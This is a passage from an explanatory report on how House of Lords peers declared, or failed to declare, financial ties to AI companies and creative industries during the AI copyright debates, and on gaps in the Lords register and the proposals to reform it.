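Berkeley declared an interest as a composer. Several other supporters of the amendments also told the House that they, or an organisation they served, had work to protect.

Black declared in both January and May that he was deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group. On 12 May he also declared that he chaired the Royal College of Music. Newspapers have large archives that AI developers want, and Black told the House that the amendment would "turbocharge an embryonic licensing market", according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, who backed the January amendments against his own Labour government, declared interests in the media and a minor copyright.

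Freyberg declared that he was an artist member of the Design and Artists Copyright Society, a collecting society that licenses works for many creators and pays them the proceeds. He cited a survey by the society in which 84% of members said they would sign up to be paid when AI used their work with their consent. The Earl of Clancarty, a visual artist, thanked the same society for its briefing, along with the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which Clement-Jones went on to chair. In the June debate another peer, speaking as a rights holder, told ministers that reassurances "do not, sadly, pay the rent, but royalties do".

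Most of these declarations made the connection clear to listeners at once, but on 12 May Baroness Benjamin declared an interest only "as per the register", five weeks after the revised Code ruled out such wording. She went on to talk about actors and singers, but listeners would have had to look up her entry to learn what she stood to gain.

Tarassenko opposed the amendments. He signed the Entrepreneurs Network's *Open letter on the Data Use and Access Bill* as "Founder and Director, Oxehealth". The letter, dated the day of the May debate, urged Parliament to reject them. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Tarassenko Alert Sample* shows that on 4 June he was one of two crossbenchers who voted against Kidron, while 51 voted with her.

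Lord Tarassenko's broader work on medical AI explains that vote better than his company does. A camera that measures breathing does not use novels or newspaper archives, so the disclosure duties would probably have affected Oxehealth little. In November 2024, however, he had described to the House how a medical language model could draw on research papers and trusted health websites, which are also copyright material.

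The rights holders' interests match their speeches more closely, but they cannot explain the vote on 12 May, when 272 peers supported the amendment, far more than had declared a tie to publishing or the arts. Lord Forsyth supported the cause as a Conservative who believed in private property, and Baroness Harding of Winscombe argued that secure ownership helps countries benefit from new technology, neither of which depends on receiving royalties. The rights holders could also speak freely under the exclusive benefit rule, because the amendments would have helped creators in general, not just the Telegraph or one society's members.

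### The March 2026 report and Baroness Owen's visit to Google

The Communications and Digital Committee returned to the question the following year and largely agreed with Kidron. It asked the government to rule out a commercial exception with an opt-out and make transparency about training data a legal duty. It also recommended that the government prioritise sovereign AI models, as Tarassenko had proposed in 2024.

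The report does not necessarily show that he had changed his mind about disclosure. The founders' letter was partly an objection to "hurried decision making", so a signatory could consistently support a legal duty that followed a proper inquiry. He had also joined the committee only weeks before it finished, and a report agreed by a whole committee is weak evidence of any one member's views.

Twelve of the 16 members who served during the inquiry declared no relevant interests. The exceptions were Tarassenko, Holmes, Baroness Wheatcroft and Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge. Wheatcroft, who left in January 2026, chaired the Financial Times's oversight and complaints committee and wrote a regular column for The New World. The other three had ties mainly to technology.

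Owen, a Conservative, declared that Google paid for her transport, accommodation and subsistence as a guest at the Google Future Forum in Oxfordshire on 5 and 6 December 2024. She registered the visit on 11 December (Consolidate's *Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge*) and joined the committee later, on 30 January 2025 (UK Parliament's *Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge*). Baroness Bull, a crossbencher, also registered hospitality and accommodation at another Google conference in May 2026 (Consolidate's *Baroness Bull*).

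The visit was relevant because Google gave written and oral evidence to the inquiry. The committee's report was not sympathetic to the company. The committee rejected the opt-out and wanted publishers to have meaningful control over whether Google used their content for search, AI training or AI-generated answers.

The committee's list omits another of Owen's interests, a seat on the advisory board of the venture capital firm Araya Ventures. She had registered it on 16 December 2025, more than two months before the report went to print. When she spoke about AI on 5 June 2026, she declared both the seat and the Google visit, and explained that the firm invests in AI (Parallel Parliament's *1 Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge debates involving the Cabinet Office* (2026)). The seat was arguably relevant to the copyright inquiry too, though that may depend on which companies the firm backs.

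In the June speech Owen argued that Britain would lose influence over AI if it tried to slow the technology down, a view an AI investor might well share. But she has also campaigned against the use of AI to make sexual images of women without their consent, and she declared free legal advice from the law firm Mishcon de Reya on that work.

### Lord Ranger's consultancies and visits

Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative who has sat on the Lords Science and Technology Committee, lists far more commercial ties. The June 2026 copy of his register entry in Consolidate's *Lord Ranger of Northwood* includes posts at six technology businesses. He advises Scrumconnect, a digital consultancy, and Athena Labs, a digital marketing company, and is a strategic communications consultant to Insight Direct, an IT services provider. He is also a non-executive director of VED 3, Ecila.Group and Automated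 Analytics.

Only the entry for Automated Analytics mentions AI, describing the company's business as "digital and AI services". Ranger advised the company on business strategy before becoming a director. The company paid for his accommodation and subsistence in Washington in January 2025, when he attended the US presidential inauguration.

That was one of a dozen visits that others helped to pay for between November 2024 and April 2026. Many had no obvious link to AI. The British–Serbian Chamber of Commerce, which he chairs, paid for five visits to Belgrade, and another visit was to wildlife parks in the Canary Islands. Two trips to Washington concerned cryptocurrency and other digital assets. But in October 2025 the Dubai World Trade Centre paid for him to speak at GITEX Global, a technology conference, and in April 2026 Digital Leaders, on whose board he sits, paid for him to lead a delegation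 of British AI experts to Vilnius.

The Dubai and Vilnius visits and the Automated Analytics directorship would be relevant to a committee inquiry on AI. His other consultancies are harder to assess, because "IT services" could range from repairing office computers to installing AI systems, and the entry does not specify which his clients provide.

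## What the register leaves out and how errors are found

Lord Ranger's entries for "IT services" are vague, but the rules require little more detail. Peers never have to register many useful details of their ties to AI companies, such as the pay, the clients or the size of a stake. When they leave out something they should have registered, it is often a journalist or campaigner who notices.

### Pay, hours and the price of hospitality

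Members of the House of Commons have to give far more detail than peers. One MP's entry, published by UK Parliament, shows £33,900 a year for 16 hours of work on an investment group's advisory board, or more than £2,100 an hour. Lord Holmes also sits on an advisory board, at Endava, but peers need only name the post and the company, so his seat could be worth a few hundred pounds or as much as the MP's.

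MPs also declare the value of hospitality. UK Parliament's *Register of Members' Financial Interests* (2026) lists £2,908.02 of hospitality that the MP Dan Aldridge received as YouTube's guest at the 2025 Glastonbury Festival, and names Google UK as the donor. Baroness Owen's declaration about her stay at Google's conference lists transport, accommodation and subsistence. Aldridge also registers an unpaid seat on the advisory board of the Software Sustainability Institute, the kind of post that peers stopped registering in April 2025.

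The main exception for peers is work for foreign governments and the bodies they control, for which members must disclose their pay. According to Hansard (2021), the official record of debates, the rule covered any new work that began after the House agreed to the Conduct Committee's report on 2 December 2020. Members with existing contracts had until the end of 2021 to agree disclosure with the client, end the relationship or take leave of absence.

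This rule probably explains some of the large sums Macartney found, such as £284,000 for advising a Middle Eastern finance ministry. He called the data on earnings "patchy at best", although a few peers give figures. One reported £108,000 a year for 18 hours' work a month, or about £500 an hour.

The foreign-government rule is also unclear in places, including two that concern technology. In Hansard's *Conduct Committee Report* (2020), one peer asked whether Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, counted as controlled by the Chinese government, since people disagreed about the facts. In Hansard's *Conduct Committee* (2021), another peer raised the case of a member who helps a company sell software to a foreign state. That member works for the company and provides no service to the state, so the pay could stay private. Pay could also stay private if an AI company selling to foreign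 ministries paid a peer for introductions.

### Stakes below the threshold

Peers need not register a shareholding worth £100,000 or less unless it gives them control of the company. MPs have an additional test and must register any stake above 15% of a company, whatever it is worth. The difference matters most for young companies. If a politician owned a fifth of an AI start-up valued at £400,000, the stake would be worth £80,000. An MP would have to register it, but a peer would only have to declare it in a relevant debate. If the company succeeds, the stake could be worth millions, but the peer would have to register it only once its value passed £100,000.

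Entries for larger shareholdings typically name the company but not the value, so a reader cannot tell a stake of £110,000 from one of £10 million. By Macartney's count, more than 260 peers hold several shareholdings worth over £100,000 each.

### Clients of law firms and lobbying firms

Apart from the exceptions for personal service companies and foreign governments, peers need not register the clients of a firm they work for. The register once had a heading for public affairs advice and services to clients. According to Hansard's *Amendments to the Rules of Conduct (Conduct Committee Report)* (2019), the Conduct Committee proposed dropping this heading in 2019, arguing that a wider ban on paid advocacy had made it unnecessary. In the same report, the committee proposed that members declare any relevant client of their firm, but only where they might reasonably be expected to know that it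 is a client, and a consultant to an international law firm will not know all of its clients.

Lord Clement-Jones's advice to DLA Piper on AI policy and regulation is an example of this gap. An earlier version of the Guide, quoted by UK Parliament, stated that "advice on public policy and current affairs" did not count as banned parliamentary advice. He could therefore have given such advice within the rules, and the register would not show whether an AI developer, a publisher or a government department had paid for it.

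Clients of lobbying firms are sometimes easier to find, because consultant lobbyists have their own register. Transparency International UK (2026) named six peers who were directors or senior partners of lobbying and political advisory firms. Three of them, Lord Wharton of Yarm, Lord Jones of Penybont and Lord Callanan, were at NorthPoint Strategy, whose registered clients include Lumi.Network, a company that teaches AI skills.

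This company is the Lumi in Viscount Camrose's register entry. Camrose told the House in November 2025 that he was a director of Lumi Network, "as set out in the register" (Hansard's *AI* (2025)). An announcement of his appointment, posted on PubAffairs, a website for lobbyists, names Lord Bellingham as chair and Prashant Raizada as co-founder, as does a press release from Lumi.Network. Bellingham is a Conservative peer, so the company has had two peers on its board. It has also hired a lobbying firm where other peers held senior posts.

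Transparency International UK said there was no suggestion that any of the six had broken the Code. Camrose had told ACOBA, the committee that advised former ministers on new jobs, that his role would involve no contact with government. ACOBA barred him from lobbying the government for Lumi for two years after he left office, until July 2026.

The three NorthPoint peers did not respond to Transparency International UK. NorthPoint replied that Callanan had not worked there for some time and that it understood he was updating his entry. If so, the register was out of date. Callanan is a former energy minister, and ACOBA issued its *Advice Letter* (2025) on the job that February. Jones had earlier told Neilan and Mian that he always follows the Code and that his contract with NorthPoint requires him to.

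The other three peers run or advise firms with no AI client named in the findings:

- Lord John of Southwark, founder of Quoin Partners, said he respected his obligations. He thought lobbying firms were attracting undue attention, because the recent breaches involved peers who advised clients as sole traders.
- Lord Barwell's firm, NorthStar Advisory, offered on its website to advise clients on whom to approach if they wanted to influence government policy. He replied that it does not in fact do this and that he knows he is not permitted to.
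- Lord Mott heads the advisory board of Trafalgar Strategy. The firm said he had never lobbied for it and would not. Transparency International UK disclosed that it had itself hired Trafalgar in the past.

John has a point about the recent cases, but they don't show that firms are safer. Undercover reporters can pose as clients of a sole trader more easily than they can find out what a peer tells colleagues inside a firm.

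Neilan and Mian found a closer tie to Palantir, a large supplier of data-analysis and AI software. Lord Watson was a paid member of an advisory board at the company and also sat on the advisory council of Lodestone, a firm that lobbied for it. Neither he nor Lodestone responded to questions from Neilan and Mian, who did not suggest that he had lobbied for Palantir.

### Descriptions and spoken declarations

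A reader who searched the register for AI companies could easily miss Lumi, because Camrose describes it there as an "educational and recruitment technology provider", according to UK Parliament. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* on the appointment, drawing on the company's website, calls it an AI-augmented learning platform for people aged 10 to 25. The letter also says that Camrose, while minister for AI, had an introductory meeting with Lumi's chief executive. His department knew of no decision that followed from the meeting, and ACOBA thought there was little risk that the job would look like a reward.

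His description of Lumi is accurate and probably satisfies the rules, which require only a broad indication of a company's business. But many companies have added AI to older products, and peers do not have to update a description when the technology behind a service changes. Any count of AI ties based on a word search will therefore be too low.

Spoken declarations can fill the gap if members name the company. Camrose did so in November 2025, when he spoke about training workers in AI. Two months earlier, when he opened a question on AI in the civil service, he had referred only to "my technology interests as set out in the register", according to UK Parliament, without saying which of his companies he thought relevant. The revised Code had ruled out that wording in April.

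Parallel Parliament gives an official count of 97 written questions with a declared interest in 2025. The count comes without the total number of written questions for the year, so it does not show whether declarations are rare. It also does not show how many of the 97 concerned AI.

### Who funds the all-party group on AI

All-party parliamentary groups are informal groups of MPs and peers interested in a particular subject. The one on AI dates from January 2017, and an outside organisation, the Big Innovation Centre, runs its secretariat. This support appears among the group's registered benefits, not in its member peers' entries.

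The first entry, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, covers the year from 23 January 2017. It lists Barclays, Deloitte, PwC, KPMG, Olswang, BP and Oxford University as paying the Big Innovation Centre to act as the group's secretariat. The entries that began in July 2018 and July 2019 list only the centre. The group has no direct financial benefits on record, so the money goes to the secretariat rather than the group.

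Readers have to look for later funders in the group's own publications. The 2023–24 programme from APPG AI (2023) has a sponsors page. A June 2026 brochure from APPG AI (2026) still lists the Big Innovation Centre as the secretariat, responsible for delivering the programme and organising the group's outputs. Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat* presents the group to industry as a chance to "engage in the policymaking and legislative processes".

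The Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists investigated the arrangement from May to October 2023. The resulting *Summary of investigation* (2023) concluded that the centre had not lobbied without registering, because the group's parliamentary officers handle all communication with ministers. The finding relies on written assurances from the centre. It also answers only a narrow legal question, since a sponsor may value meeting legislators even if nobody at the meeting writes to a minister.

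Lord Clement-Jones's old entries list him as a consultant until 2021 to the Big Innovation Centre, India, whose name suggests a link with the secretariat. His entry would have shown that consultancy, but not who was funding the group.

### How errors come to light

The largest correction to company descriptions began with an article on the news website openDemocracy. *Dozens of Lords accused of ‘shocking lack of transparency’ over financial interests* identified 54 interests, held by 42 peers, that seemed to lack the required description. Tom Brake, a former MP who directs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, formally complained about most of the peers.

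The Commissioner for Standards investigated 25 peers and found that 24 had broken the rules, according to openDemocracy's *Alan Sugar among 24 lords to have broken finance rules*. The exception was the Duke of Wellington, who had given the details elsewhere. The Commissioner called the breaches minor and inadvertent and imposed no sanction, because each peer had corrected their entry. He also promised to check descriptions in the next annual audit of the register and to have new entries checked before publication.

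Several of the companies were probably of little public interest. Lord Polak said that his had never traded. But Baroness Mone's company was developing an app for entrepreneurs, which was not clear from its name, MMI Global Unlimited. The checks should catch an entry with no description, but they are less likely to catch an accurate one that doesn't mention AI.

The Guardian found that Lord Darzi, a surgeon and professor at Imperial College London, had not registered holdings in healthcare companies. According to Felix, Imperial's student newspaper, his lawyers told the Guardian that he had not realised peers must register share options, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, and called the failure "an oversight". He acknowledged that he should have declared them. The options came with his directorships at companies including Evelo, Montai Therapeutics and Harbinger Health. At least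 two of these use AI: Montai to search for drugs and Harbinger to develop blood tests for cancer. The register shows directorships, but someone who saw only a directorship there would not have known that Darzi stood to gain if the company's value rose.

Reporters also uncovered more serious breaches by posing as clients. Lord Dannatt and Lord Evans of Watford referred themselves to the Commissioner after undercover journalists recorded them. The Commissioner judged that Dannatt had expressed a clear willingness to provide paid parliamentary services (Hansard (2025)). Mace's *Two peers face suspension from House of Lords for breaking lobbying rules* (2025) reported that over two years he had also offered to arrange meetings with ministers for companies in fertiliser, defence and mining. Evans offered parliamentary services to supposed clients of his son's company, of which he owned a third.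 He had also sponsored events in the House for the company and asked other peers to speak at them (Hansard (2025)).

In such cases the Commissioner investigates, the Conduct Committee reports and the House votes on any suspension. The House considered both reports on 8 December 2025, and Transparency International UK listed both men as suspended the following June. A member can avoid suspension by leaving the House. Lord Chadlington retired after the committee published its findings from the third detailed investigation into his contacts with health ministers during the pandemic, so there was no motion to suspend him (Hansard, 2026).

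Although these cases did not centre on AI companies, they show how little an entry can reveal about conduct. Even a full account of Evans's shareholding would not have disclosed what he was offering clients.

### Reforms and objections

The 2025 review lets Commissioners settle minor technical breaches under a quicker, simpler procedure and publish the details only after resolving the case. Viscount Hailsham wanted contested cases to go to an independent tribunal, with legal representation and cross-examination, as in the professions. Baroness Manningham-Buller replied that this would be slower and costlier, would deter some victims of bullying and harassment from complaining, and would end the House's regulation of its own members (Parallel Parliament). Hailsham did not press for a vote.

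Macartney's proposal would do most to fill these gaps. He wants peers to give fuller and more consistent details of their earnings, the time they spend and the services they provide. Lawyers and consultants may object that clients are entitled to confidentiality, an argument that also arose over the foreign-government rule. The answer in 2021 was that members could warn clients before taking the work, so anyone who then hired them had accepted disclosure. That answer would work equally well for peers who advise AI companies, though some clients might go elsewhere.

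Transparency International UK wants a broader ban that would make peers choose between sitting in the House and holding any interest in an organisation that lobbies Parliament for clients. It also wants peers to keep reporting their interests while on leave of absence. NorthPoint's peers would clearly face that choice. Clement-Jones once co-chaired DLA Piper's government relations practice, and he might face it too if the firm still lobbies for clients. The ban would not affect Holmes's technology companies if they lobby only for themselves.

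The CIPR proposed regular reviews of the register, compulsory training and a wider lobbying register that would include companies' own lobbyists. An AI developer with its own public affairs staff would then have to record its dealings with peers. The CIPR also suggested considering a salary for peers if the House restricts their outside work. A salary would meet a practical objection to a ban, but it would cost public money, and a ban might still drive away people who want to keep working in their field.

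In February 2026, the peer who defended outside jobs objected to ministers' request for another review of the lobbying rules. The peer argued that conduct was "a matter for this House and not for the Government", and noted that the committee had carried out a major review earlier in the same session (Westminster Brief). On the same day, the government promised legislation to remove peerages from people who bring the House into disrepute (Parallel Parliament).

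In July the Ethics and Integrity Commission, the government's ethics adviser, called for urgent action on lobbying but found financial disclosure broadly sound, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Ethics and Integrity Commission on the EIC's Report* (2026). The report was about access to government decisions, so this finding is weak evidence about the Lords register. The Commission also recommended a tenfold increase in fines for lobbyists who break the rules, to £75,000 (Morning Star's *Government watchdog calls for lobbying crackdown*).

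In late November, the day before the Commons was due to debate lobbying transparency, Geoghegan (2026) wrote in *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?* that much of Labour's promised clean-up of politics was still unfinished.
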